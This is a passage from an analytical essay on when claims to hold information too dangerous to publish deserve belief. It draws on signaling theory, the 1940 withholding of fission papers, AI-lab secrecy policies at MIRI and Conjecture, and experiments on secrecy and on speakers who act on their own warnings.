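The loss becomes evidence when a competent person has seen the paper and will say so. A bluffer then needs a paper good enough to fool this witness, which could easily cost him 14 or be impossible for him. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give a reason to expect this protection to weaken, which is that generative AI lets people produce with little effort work that used to take long thought. A plausible technical manuscript is one example. If AI halved both costs, to 3 for holders and 7 for bluffers, and being believed were worth 10, some bluffers would find the act worthwhile and belief would settle at 70%.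 If AI made the two costs equal, the manuscript would not be evidence of a real secret unless the witness could tell good content from good presentation.

### The papers that the *Physical Review* held back

Nuclear physicists set up a system of witnesses around 1940, though they meant it to protect credit rather than to make their claims believable. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried since the early 1930s that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. In the spring of 1939, he and several colleagues proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships keep sending papers on uranium fission to journals, which would delay printing them. According to the historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, submitting the papers was meant to certify who had made each discovery first.

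The plan failed because one group of holders, Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, had too much to lose by withholding. The team doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. If others published first, it would lose the credit and might have trouble raising money to develop nuclear power. In Spence's terms, a rival who may publish the same result raises a holder's cost of withholding, perhaps above the benefit. In April 1939, the team published an estimate of the number of neutrons released in each fission. German scientists then wrote to their government about uranium, and research programs followed in Britain and Germany.

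In February 1940, Szilard sent the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, a paper on chain reactions in uranium and carbon and asked the editor, John Tate, to hold it. In April, Tate told him that the journal would publish the paper but that he should condense it, so an expert had judged it worth printing before the long delay began. Szilard later recalled that he had also used the paper as leverage. Albert Einstein wrote that it would appear in due course if the government took no interest, and the government's uranium committee then met and asked Szilard to defer publication. A bluffer can't make that threat because he has nothing to publish, but someone who really fears the consequences of publishing ought to hesitate before making it.

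In late May, Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that uranium-238 would turn into a new fissionable element in a reactor. Turner hadn't realized that he had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb. The *Physical Review* printed his paper in 1946.

The physicist Gregory Breit made the practice systematic. He asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, whose members passed them around by mail, released the harmless ones and held the rest. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth report) dates his proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. The committee was at work that summer, without government involvement and long before the United States entered the war.

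Breit told the editors that he expected the papers to be published in the end, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. A scientist with a real secret would then get credit late instead of losing it, but would still give something up. Szilard had argued that for a physicist without an established name, not publishing was "a sacrifice which he should not be asked to make" without compensation, such as an addition to his salary. A bluffer would have needed a paper that specialists such as Enrico Fermi judged both sound and sensitive. The committee also checked whether each paper was dangerous, which is what a sincere author is most likely to get wrong.

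The discovery of plutonium went through this system. In *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*, Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues (1946) reported that they had bombarded uranium and found signs of a new element. The journal received their letter on January 28, 1941, and printed it with that date and a note that it had been "voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war." A second letter confirming the finding arrived that March. Both appeared in April 1946, more than five years after the journal received the first.

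APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes Tate's role in releasing them. In March 1946, he had a list of eighteen withheld letters and articles. Their authors favored publication, and Tate wrote to Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, to give him a chance to object. Condon agreed to publication but, amid "spy scare hysteria," suggested consulting Richard Tolman, who had led the Manhattan Project's declassification committee. Tolman replied that neither author nor editor was legally obliged to ask anyone, but that a prudent editor would take advice. The surviving letters don't show whether Tate did. Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951 for work that included discovering plutonium.

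If the journal had not recorded when it received the paper, a physicist who said in 1946 that he had known about element 94 since early 1941 would have been asking people to take his word for it. Anybody could have learned about plutonium after the government described it publicly in August 1945. The date of receipt showed that the authors had made a specific claim in early 1941, and later work showed that the claim was right. The note in the journal doesn't show how much the authors feared a German bomb, but that hardly matters when readers can check the paper itself.

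Szilard also kept a cruder record. Soon after submitting his paper, he found a mistake on page 21, rewrote the page and mailed himself a photographic copy. In 1946, he offered Tate the postmark, February 21, 1940, as proof of when he had made the correction. A postmark, like newer methods of sealing evidence, can show when a page existed, but a reader like Tate has to judge whether the page is any good.

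The arrangement worked partly because, as Weart explains, nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office. Few fields have a single office like that. Every witness is also another person who might leak the secret. Joliot's team doubted that copies circulating among laboratories in four countries could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union. If each reader independently had a 2% chance of letting a secret slip, the chance that at least one of ten would do so is about 18%. Outsiders could also see that something was missing. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* was appearing once a month instead of twice because so little new, nonsecret research remained.

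### Companies that stop publishing

A company may withhold a result for commercial reasons. Suppose an AI company would gain 2 in reputation by publishing a new training method and lose 5 by helping its competitors. It is then better off by 3 if it keeps quiet, whether or not the method is dangerous, so its silence is not evidence of a hazard.

Google DeepMind's publication rules show how hard it is for outsiders to tell the motives apart. In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that, according to current and former researchers, the company had made publication harder. They described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and an approval process that often required researchers to convince several staff members. Their sources said the company was reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made its own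 Gemini models look bad. One current researcher couldn't imagine it now publishing something like the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design rival companies have used to build their language models.

These are commercial reasons, and the accounts come from people who were mostly unhappy with the change. The rules could still keep a dangerous method out of print. But if such a company withholds 95% of its hazardous methods and 90% of the harmless ones that competitors would like to have, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Learning that it has withheld a method should then raise the estimated probability that the method is dangerous from 5% to 5.3%.

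A uniform embargo also can't single out dangerous papers. If a laboratory delays every strategic paper by six months, it treats the dangerous ones like the rest. Spence described a similar outcome in the job market, in which every worker gets a certain amount of education because employers assume that anyone without it has low productivity. The requirement is stable and everyone bears its cost, but employers learn nothing from it.

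Outsiders learn more from a company's secrecy when withholding hurts the company, for instance when it gives up revenue by not selling a model it has already built. Secrecy is also informative when the company publishes commercially valuable methods but withholds a result that no competitor would pay for. A hazard is then a more natural explanation than commercial advantage, though the company may also be avoiding embarrassment.

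The same confound affects companies that want to be believed. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, notes that the information needed to show that AI work is harmless may compromise intellectual property or security. He suggests neutral auditors who could confirm particular claims without passing on all the evidence. A company claiming a dangerous result could use them too, and its refusal would be informative, since an auditor bound to secrecy threatens its trade secrets much less than publication does. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that declarations of ethical commitment can't signal ethical intent on their own. For any signal, she asks how easily someone could send it without behaving as it implies.

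### Acting as though the claim were true

People who claim to know of a danger can be judged by whether they act like it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2009) used the term *credibility-enhancing displays* for actions that would be costly to someone who didn't believe what they were saying. These costs can fall at different times. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which concerns how the United States might reassure rivals about its use of powerful AI, distinguishes sunk costs, which the sender pays once, installment costs, which she keeps paying, "tying hands," in which she pays only if she breaks her word, and reducible costs, which she can later lower.

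#### Stopping one's own research

A researcher who thinks her line of work will lead to something terrible can stop doing it. This is an installment cost, which she bears every year that she works on something less rewarding. It has the same flaw as forgone credit, because a researcher whose work was going nowhere gives up little by abandoning it. Stopping is a more credible signal if the project was thriving, with funding and results that outsiders could judge.

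Sincere researchers don't always stop their work. Szilard kept working on chain reactions while trying to keep them secret, because he feared Germany would get there first. Those who do stop may start again. Patell and Guest point out that a signal that is credible when the sender's aims are fixed can fail when those aims may change, and a researcher's fears may fade after a few years or a good job offer.

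Suppose 60% of people who sincerely think their work is catastrophic would stop, against 5% of people who only say so. Stopping then multiplies the odds that a speaker is sincere by 12, and carrying on multiplies them by about 0.42. If a researcher started with an even chance of being sincere, the chance would rise to 92% after stopping and fall to 30% after carrying on. Carrying on is probably more revealing when the person gives no reason for it.

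#### Leaving a job and giving up equity

A salary is worth about the same to a frightened employee as to a cynical one, so resigning doesn't obviously meet Spence's condition. Wojtowicz and DeDeo show that resigning can still work as a signal, because a signal can also separate people who face the same cost but get different benefits. Suppose leaving costs anyone 12 and being believed is worth 10. An employee who thinks the company is building something terrible also gains 5 in relief at no longer helping, so she gains 3 overall by leaving. One who thinks the work is harmless would lose 2, so he stays.

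Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing put at risk equity he had already earned. The *New York Times* valued the equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After the agreements became public, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back former employees' vested equity. The reversal doesn't weaken the evidence, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

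NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, before his equity had vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans. Anyone who leaves a company early forfeits unvested equity, whatever their reason. The sacrifice therefore shows that Coxon wanted to leave, but we have only his warning as evidence of why. Kokotajlo, by contrast, could have left and kept his money by signing a document, so he was prepared to give it up specifically for the freedom to criticize.

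Both cases are good evidence of sincerity, but both men were warning about AI in general, so neither case shows much about whether a person who leaves has a particular dangerous idea. At most, resigning from a research team shows that the speaker had access to unpublished work, which makes it a little more likely that she has seen something specific.

#### Staking money on a forecast

Secret knowledge sometimes implies a prediction about events that everyone can see. Suppose a researcher has a cheaper method of training AI systems and thinks there is a 70% chance that some company will reach a stated milestone on a small budget within three years. Everyone else puts the chance at 20%. If she bets $1,000 at even odds, she expects to gain $400, while a bluffer who thinks the chance is 20% expects to lose $600. The bet meets Spence's condition as long as being believed is worth less than $600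 to the bluffer. At four-to-one odds, which are fair for a 20% chance, the bluffer would expect to lose nothing, so the bet would not deter bluffing.

Unlike a resignation, a bet eventually tests the belief itself. A mistaken researcher is as willing to bet as a holder, but he has a 20% chance of winning and the holder has a 70% chance, so a win multiplies the odds that the researcher is a holder by 3.5. A listener who starts at the 12.5% ceiling for sincere speakers would then raise her belief to 33%. However, she has to wait three years for the result, and the terms of the bet give others a hint about where to look.

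Nobody can collect on a bet after the end of the world, so whoever predicts it has to be paid first. The economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. That is the same as borrowing $100 at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone with credit card debt might have accepted those terms even if they thought the danger was nonsense, so the bet is weak evidence even that Yudkowsky was sincere, though there were already better reasons to think he was.

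| Conduct | Is the speaker sincere? | Does she have a specific idea? | Is the idea right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says she gave up a paper nobody has seen | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Gives a paper to a competent witness, who holds it | Some evidence | Strong evidence | As good as the witness's judgment |
| Stops a thriving line of research | Good evidence | Weak evidence | Almost none |
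| Resigns or gives up equity | Good evidence | Weak evidence | Almost none |
| Bets at odds that would cost a bluffer money | Good evidence | Weak evidence | Some, once the bet settles |

### Sacrifices that pay

Kokotajlo is much better known now than when he worked at OpenAI. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. A skeptic could say that the influence he gained with his audience more than made up for the equity he gave up, so he made no real sacrifice.

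Only the net cost of a signal counts. Spence said that other returns to education, such as status, should be added to the wage. He also warned that if education were too rewarding for its cost, everybody would invest in it and it might stop working as a signal. But the reward has to be large before that happens. Suppose an act costs holders of real secrets 6 and bluffers 14, being believed is worth 10, and anyone who performs the act also gains some fame. If fame is worth 3, a bluffer still loses by acting. If it is worth 5, some bluffers act, and the listener's belief that someone who acts has a real secret falls to 90%. If it is worth 10, that belief falls to 40%. The act becomes worthless as a signal only when fame is worth about 13.5, which offsets nearly all of a bluffer's cost.

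The fame a person could expect when deciding also matters. Most people who leave jobs on principle stay obscure. If one in twenty becomes famous and gains 100 by it, the average leaver gains 5, but the public mostly hears from the famous one. An unknown engineer's resignation is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity than the same resignation by someone with a large following and a book to sell.

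Influence also isn't worth the same to everyone. A person who fears a technology wants influence to do something about it, and she may value it at 8, while a bluffer who only likes attention values it at 2. Rewarding people with influence can then make the separation sharper, as relief did for the employee who resigned. But a campaigner who wants the research stopped regardless of what she has found would also value the influence at 8. Her sacrifice is evidence that she cares about the cause, but she would have made it without any secret.

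## Experiments: how people respond to secrecy and to speakers who act on their warnings

The calculations so far assume that speakers bluff whenever it benefits them and that listeners apply Bayes' rule, but real people do neither reliably. Psychologists have tested whether secrecy makes information look better and whether speakers persuade more people when they follow their own advice. Economists have measured how often people lie when lying carries no penalty. None of these experiments involved judging a hazard claim, so applying the results to such claims requires some argument.

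The psychologists measured only what persuades people, which may not be reliable. The economists also learned something about reliability, because they knew the true answer and could count the false messages.

### Information that someone calls secret

Simmel thought that people overrate whatever others keep from them, but he had no measurements. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports some from three experiments about American foreign policy. A press article, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), describes the first two. In the first, 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers and recommended whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians. They had one favorable and one unfavorable fact about each. Both groups read the same facts, but one was told that the unfavorable facts were classified and the favorable ones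 public, and the other was told the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, support averaged 2.53 when the unfavorable facts were secret and 3.01 when the favorable ones were.

In the second experiment, 56 students read two real government papers about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council. Each student saw a "declassified" stamp on only one of them. Students who thought the council's paper had been secret gave it an average of 8 out of 11 for quality, and students who thought it had always been public gave it 6.89. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, gives the averages over both papers as 7.46 for secret and 6.93 for public. If equal numbers of students saw each version, the State Department paper must have scored about 6.9 with the stamp and 7.0 without it, so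 the whole difference would come from the council's paper. Fifty-six students are too few to settle whether secrecy raises the ratings of some documents more than others, but the effect may be less general than the averages suggest.

The third experiment is closer to the case of an advocate with a secret reason. According to the researchers' account, quoted in *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013), participants read a 1978 memo by members of the National Security Council about selling fighter jets to Taiwan, and learned that the council had used it to make decisions. Those who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and judged the council's decisions to be wiser. An advocate who says she bases her call for a ban on secret knowledge might get the same benefit.

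However, everyone in these experiments could read the secret, unlike a listener who hears a hazard claim. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) studies a situation more like that listener's, in which unnamed officials selectively reveal foreign policy secrets. Based on two survey experiments with nationally representative samples, it argues that such communication can raise public support for military force because people infer that the policy is succeeding. But the officials still disclose something, and listeners already know that governments have secrets, whereas they don't know whether a researcher has any.

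People may be right to trust secret information more. Travers and his coauthors accept that it is sometimes better, especially when rivals are competing. In a comment under Richey's post, a reader signing as Dick Heuer objected to calling this preference a bias. A bias is a systematic error, he wrote, so somebody would have to show that the public information is more likely to be correct. He has a point about government documents. If officials classify 60% of accurate reports and 40% of inaccurate ones, the label multiplies the odds that a report is accurate by 1.5, and a reader should take account of it.

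But this depends on who applies the label. An official who classifies a report usually follows rules and gains little from the decision, although Travers and his coauthors note that some people classify documents to make them seem important. A person who makes a hazard claim applies the label to her own idea and gets the credit for having it. If she would call the idea secret whether or not it was any good, the label doesn't change the odds that it is good. Listeners who learned to trust secrecy from government documents would then be applying a sound rule to a claim it doesn't fit.

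### Warnings that attract

A hazard claim is a warning as well as a secret. In 1996, the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack asked whether warning labels on violent television programs deter viewers (the "tainted fruit" effect) or attract them (the "forbidden fruit" effect). In *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect*, Gosselt et al. (2012) report that research, mostly from the United States, suggests that labels attract children and adolescents. An overview they cite found that high age ratings and content warnings made products more attractive to people aged 8 to 17 but may deter younger children.

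A later study, whose abstract appears in the blog post *Are warning labels a terrible idea?* (2012), tested 900 people in five age groups, from age 9 to over 21. They read descriptions of violent and nonviolent programs and rated how much they wanted to watch them. Some descriptions had a warning label, some had a label that gave information but no advice, and some had no label. Warning labels made people of every age more interested in the violent programs, but information labels didn't. The researchers had predicted this from reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom.

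Wanting to watch a program is different from believing a claim about it, so these results don't show that "too dangerous to share" makes a statement more convincing. They suggest that it makes the subject more interesting. A hazard claim gives others a clue, and it may also make more of them want to look. A researcher who quietly says which area worries her, without telling the audience that it can't be trusted with the details, may provoke less of this interest. But a television viewer can watch the program, while a hazard claim withholds the information, and only another experiment could show whether that strengthens or weakens the attraction.

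### How often people lie when lying is free

Participants in experiments are more honest than people in the status-seeker model, where everyone without a secret ends up claiming to have one. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 429 treatments from 90 papers, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, a participant privately sees a random outcome, such as the roll of a die, and receives money equal to the number she reports. The researcher can't tell whether any one report is false but can see whether a group's reports are too high on average.

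Participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. With a six-sided die, honest reports would average 3.5 and fully dishonest ones 6, so this result would correspond to an average of about 4.1. The pattern held when researchers raised the stakes 500-fold.

Reporting a private die roll resembles making a hazard claim in one important way, because nobody can catch an individual liar. It is encouraging that people still hold back. But a participant who reports a 6 after rolling a 2 knows that she is lying, while "I know something dangerous" is vague enough that a researcher with a half-formed worry can say it without feeling dishonest. So a dislike of lying probably restrains people who would have to invent a secret from nothing much more than people who would only have to exaggerate.

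People also consider whom a lie would hurt. In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) had one participant send another a message about which of two payment options would earn the receiver more money. Only the sender knew the amounts. The receiver then chose an option, which determined what both were paid. Gneezy varied how much the sender would gain and how much the receiver would lose if the receiver believed a lie.

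The last column of the table applies Gneezy's results to the earlier group of a hundred researchers, on the assumption that the sixty with no dangerous idea bluff as often as his senders lied and that 80% of the other forty claim to have one.

| Sender's gain from the lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | Listener's belief in a hazard claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 7.5% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 9.5% |
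| $10 | $10 | 52% | 6.3% |

Senders lied less when the receiver had more to lose and more when they had more to gain. Gneezy also let other participants choose directly between the same payments, without sending a message. In the three versions, 66%, 42% and 90% of them chose the option that paid them more. People were therefore more willing to choose the higher payment directly than to lie to get it.

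For hazard claims, though, it makes little difference whether the population is honest or dishonest. Belief ranges only from 6.3% to 9.5% in the table, and even complete honesty would raise it only to 12.5%, because sincere speakers can be mistaken. It is also hard to say which row best fits a bluffer. Her listeners may lose a great deal if they act on a false alarm, but she can't see their losses and may think that alarm does good.

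About 78% of Gneezy's receivers followed the message, which was usually the better choice because roughly a third of the messages were false. But receivers didn't know what the sender stood to gain, so those whose senders could gain $10 by lying couldn't tell that most of the messages in their group were false. An audience that can't see what a speaker gains from a hazard claim is in the same position.

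#### Why speakers reveal more than theory predicts

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's model of the biased advocate in the laboratory. As the model predicts, speakers conveyed less when their interests differed more from the listener's, and average earnings came very close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But speakers revealed more of the truth, and listeners relied on their messages more, than that equilibrium predicts. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, summarize 25 years of such experiments and report support for the prediction that communication declines as interests diverge, but little or none for the exact equilibrium predictions.

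How much this helps a listener depends on why speakers are so forthcoming. Cai and Wang tried to explain speakers' openness by people's limited ability to reason strategically. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, compared that kind of explanation with a preference for honesty by having teams make the decisions. They found that the vast majority of truthful messages were also the best replies to what the speakers expected of their listeners. This suggests that many speakers in these games tell the truth because they expect to benefit, and would lie if they thought lying would work better. The die-rolling results suggest that some honesty is not strategic, since those participants had no listener to outguess. But anyone who has noticed that audiences reward hazard claims has a reason to lie that many laboratory speakers may not have seen.

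In the simplest of these experiments, as Blume, Lai and Lim explain in their survey, one informed speaker sends one message to one listener. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two speakers sent messages to the same listener at once, and the listener didn't know exactly what either of them wanted. Both speakers exaggerated, and they did so more as the experiment went on, until communication broke down. A long public argument between people who fear a technology and people who profit from it looks more like this experiment than like Cai and Wang's. Listeners can therefore expect to learn less from rival campaigners than the extra honesty in the simpler games suggests.

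### Speakers who do what they recommend

Henrich's theory of credibility-enhancing displays starts from the problem that people can easily mislead learners by what they say. His standard example is a person who says an unfamiliar mushroom is safe to eat. If she eats one, an observer has much better evidence that she believes it, because a poisonous one could kill her.

The example differs slightly from Spence's diploma, which is a burden even to the more productive worker, because someone who believes the mushroom is safe benefits from eating it. So a display doesn't have to be a sacrifice, and a listener can look for things that a person who believed the hazard claim would want to do anyway. A biologist who thinks a common laboratory strain is dangerous will stop handling it without protection, whether or not anyone is watching, while someone inventing the danger would find the precautions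 a nuisance.

The mushroom is unusual because eating it also tests the belief. If the eater is still healthy the next day, the mushroom is probably safe, whatever she thought. Most displays show only what the person believes. Researchers have mainly used Henrich's theory to explain religious commitment, and one earlier study found that people who remembered more such displays from the adults who raised them reported stronger belief in God. But followers of incompatible religions all make such displays, so a display doesn't show that the belief behind it is true.

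#### Solar panels in Connecticut

Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues tested the theory outside religion in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018). They studied a program that recruited a volunteer organizer in each of 58 towns, with about 1.4 million residents in total, to persuade people to install solar panels. Organizers who installed panels through the program recruited 62.8% more residents than organizers who didn't. A near-final draft, which covered 56 towns, reported a difference of 38%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

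Organizers weren't randomly assigned to install panels, so those who did may have been keener or may have worked in towns with better installers. The researchers therefore also compared organizers by whether their roofs got enough sun, which affects whether they can install panels but shouldn't affect how hard they campaign. In the draft, towns whose organizers had installed panels had about 19 more installations by the ordinary comparison and about 27 more by the comparison based on roofs. An organizer with a shaded roof may work in a town where many roofs are shaded, which could itself reduce installations. The ordinary comparison gave a similar result after the researchers adjusted for the number of suitable homes.

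They then ran three randomized experiments online. In the first, 200 participants read the same appeal from an organizer who had either chosen to install panels or chosen not to. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their own likelihood of installing panels at an average of 5.06 if the organizer had chosen to install them and 3.97 if not. Participants' impressions of what the organizer really believed accounted for almost all of the difference.

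The second experiment, with 399 participants, separated the organizer's beliefs from his conduct. Participants imagined that they had accidentally overheard him speaking in confidence about solar power. The average was 4.89 when he hadn't installed panels but privately praised them, and 2.46 when he had installed them but privately doubted their benefits. Once participants knew what the organizer thought, the effect of his conduct fell to about a third of its earlier size.

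This suggests that people use conduct to infer belief and stop relying on it when they have better evidence. For a hazard claim, better evidence might be what the speaker says to close colleagues, or wrote in private notes before there was an audience. Such statements can be more informative than a public gesture, provided the speaker didn't expect them to get out.

In the third experiment, 1,206 participants read about organizers who did or didn't follow their own advice on four less common behaviors: wearing a mask when sick, replacing a lawn, buying carbon offsets for flights and buying only used goods. The organizers' conduct mattered in all four cases, but its effect was less than half as large as in the first solar experiment.

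These experiments always compared an organizer who acted with one who had declined to. No group heard an appeal without learning what the organizer did, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from people rewarding action and how much from their penalizing hypocrisy. People who hear a hazard claim often know nothing about the speaker's conduct, and may not react like either group.

Copying a solar organizer is also easier to justify than believing a researcher. Someone who has looked into panels and bought them probably knows whether they save money, so her belief is decent evidence. A researcher's sincere belief in a secret danger is weaker evidence, because she could easily be mistaken. If listeners move from believing that she is sincere to believing that she is right as readily as the participants moved from the organizer's belief to their own plans, they will give too much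 weight to a resignation or similar sacrifice.

#### Climate researchers' own carbon footprints

Experiments on climate scientists distinguish more clearly between whether a speaker is persuasive and whether the speaker is right. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016), in *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility*, ran two online surveys of about 3,000 Americans. Participants read a climate researcher's advice about flying less, saving energy at home and taking public transportation, and a description of the researcher's own carbon footprint. They found the researcher more credible, and were more willing to follow the advice, when the footprint was small. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) quotes Attari as saying that researchers, including the three who ran the study, need to make strong efforts to reduce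 their own footprints.

A later study by some of the same researchers extended this from personal advice to public policy. According to Indiana University's *Study shows individual climate action boosts systemic change* (2019), the 3,600 participants each read one of six policy proposals, and their support depended partly on the advocate's personal carbon footprint. In a second study, a large footprint reduced support much less if the researcher advocating the policy had since shrunk it.

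How much a scientist flies has almost no bearing on whether the climate is warming or whether a carbon policy would work, and anyone can examine the evidence for either. Her conduct influenced participants anyway. This is partly reasonable, since someone who won't follow her own advice may know that it is impractical. But if conduct influences people this much when the evidence is public, it may influence them more when the evidence is secret and they have little else to go on.

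The effect will probably help some holders and hurt others. A researcher who warns about AI while continuing to build it will probably seem less believable, though she may have stayed because she can do the most about the danger there. A person who spent years on the research and then stopped may recover most of her credibility, if the finding about speakers who reduced their carbon footprints carries over. Bluffers can work this out too, and will prefer whichever visible change of conduct requires the least sacrifice.

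Attari, Krantz and Weber left open whether the effect on credibility lasts and whether researchers' personal conduct influences lawmakers as it does the public. Many people with a secret reason for a public policy are trying to persuade lawmakers, who can sometimes ask to hear the reason in private.

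## Testimony: withheld ideas among AI safety researchers

Nobody has run an experiment on hazard claims. The closest substitute is the experience of AI safety researchers, who have spent years withholding ideas from one another and arguing about whether this helps.

### MIRI stops publishing

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most of its research private. Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2018 update our new research directions* that results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. He called this "nondisclosed-by-default" research. At the time, AI researchers routinely posted their papers online before peer review, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the decision the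 most extreme reaction yet.

Soares favored delaying the release of MIRI's alignment research, possibly for a very long time, because he thought it very hard to tell in advance what an insight would lead to. He didn't claim that MIRI had a dangerous secret. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its builders intend, and he thought a success there might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks an upper and a lower bound on every number, which guards against rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory can't classify a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning.

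Several of his other reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and outsiders would get little from them. Researchers also reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where they didn't have to vet an idea for misuse before saying it. These reasons apply to harmless ideas as well, so a listener who learns only that MIRI has withheld a result learns almost nothing about whether it is dangerous. The same is true when a company that delays every paper delays one more.

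MIRI had worried about its own ideas before. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, wasn't dangerous before releasing it. She said MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, a theory of rational choice. Soares remarks in the same post that machine learning researchers don't use logical induction or a successor of timeless decision theory, and were never meant to. In both cases, people at MIRI suspected a hazard, published the idea, and saw no sign of harm. But MIRI published these ideas because it had decided they were safe, so they aren't evidence of how often its suspicions about the ideas it withheld were right.

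Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and judge new researchers. He also expected MIRI to get less feedback from outsiders and to have more trouble raising money, because donors couldn't see whether the work deserved support. Donors did notice this problem. In an online discussion of the policy, one critic listed other reasons an organization might stay silent: it may have produced nothing worth publishing, its members may enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets, or it may be doing something bad.

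The private research did not go well. In 2018, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon," and that some of his colleagues hoped it would lead to attacks on every basic alignment problem. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the directions it had begun in 2017. A companion summary quoted Soares as saying that these directions had "largely failed," because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort. MIRI's 2024 strategy update repeated that judgment and put policy and communications ahead of research.

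The failure of this alignment approach shows that people who had seen all of the secret work were too optimistic about it. An outsider who took their excitement as evidence would have been too optimistic as well. The secrets could still have been harmful, because a failed approach to alignment could contain ideas that would help somebody build a more powerful system.

MIRI's admission that its private research had failed is good evidence that its leaders had been sincere, though they had been wrong about how well the work would go. Outsiders had no way to discover that the research had stalled, and an organization that cared only about its reputation could have gone on hinting at progress for years.

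### Conjecture's rules for keeping secrets

Conjecture, an AI safety company based in London, took a more formal approach. In 2022, it published its internal policy on information hazards, which it defined narrowly as information that speeds up the arrival of AGI. It argued that it needed a policy because secrets shared with everybody would leak. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each it is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%.

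If each person is 95% reliable, five people keep a secret 77% of the time. This calculation assumes that employees slip up independently, but it makes a good case for small groups. Conjecture therefore marks every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while a private one is open to named groups, such as the staff of another safety organization. Chief executive Connor Leahy, the coordinator, has access to everything. Anybody who leaks on purpose, including senior managers, loses their job.

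The rules make it easy to make a project secret and hard to lift the secrecy. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Any project that could "conceivably" lead to more powerful AI should start out secret. Publishing a private project requires the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The company was considering Yudkowsky and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as trusted outsiders.

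A broad secrecy rule is sensible for a company that would rather hide ten harmless ideas than leak one bad one, but it makes the label "secret" weak evidence of danger. If 5% of projects are hazardous, and the rule covers 95% of those and half of the harmless ones, learning that a project is secret raises the chance that it is hazardous from 5% to about 9%.

Employees are also not supposed to volunteer that they are keeping a secret, and ideally people outside a project shouldn't know how many secret projects exist. An employee who is asked directly should admit to following a secrecy policy and explain the reasons for it. Conjecture even considers it hazardous to reveal an interest in using a *published* technique to train networks faster, because that draws attention to the technique. So if someone who works under such rules brings up a dangerous secret unprompted, they are breaking the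 rules, which is a reason to trust the claim less.

### Millidge's case against hazard claims

The most detailed criticism comes from Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher who had worked at Conjecture. He wrote in 2023 that he had joined the alignment community believing in secrecy but changed his mind after seeing how it worked. He assumed that most people involved were acting in good faith. He also said that real hazards exist, and that someone who finds a way to train AI systems a hundred times faster should generally keep it quiet.

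Millidge's central complaint is that people can gain status, but not lose it, by claiming that their ideas are too dangerous to share. They appear to have powerful ideas and to handle them responsibly, and nobody else can show that the ideas are bad without seeing them. As he put it, "it is impossible to short an infohazard." Short selling lets people who think a stock is overpriced bet against it, which tends to bring the price down. When only believers can trade, the price reflects the views of the most enthusiastic among them. Millidge thought secret ideas become overrated in the same way.

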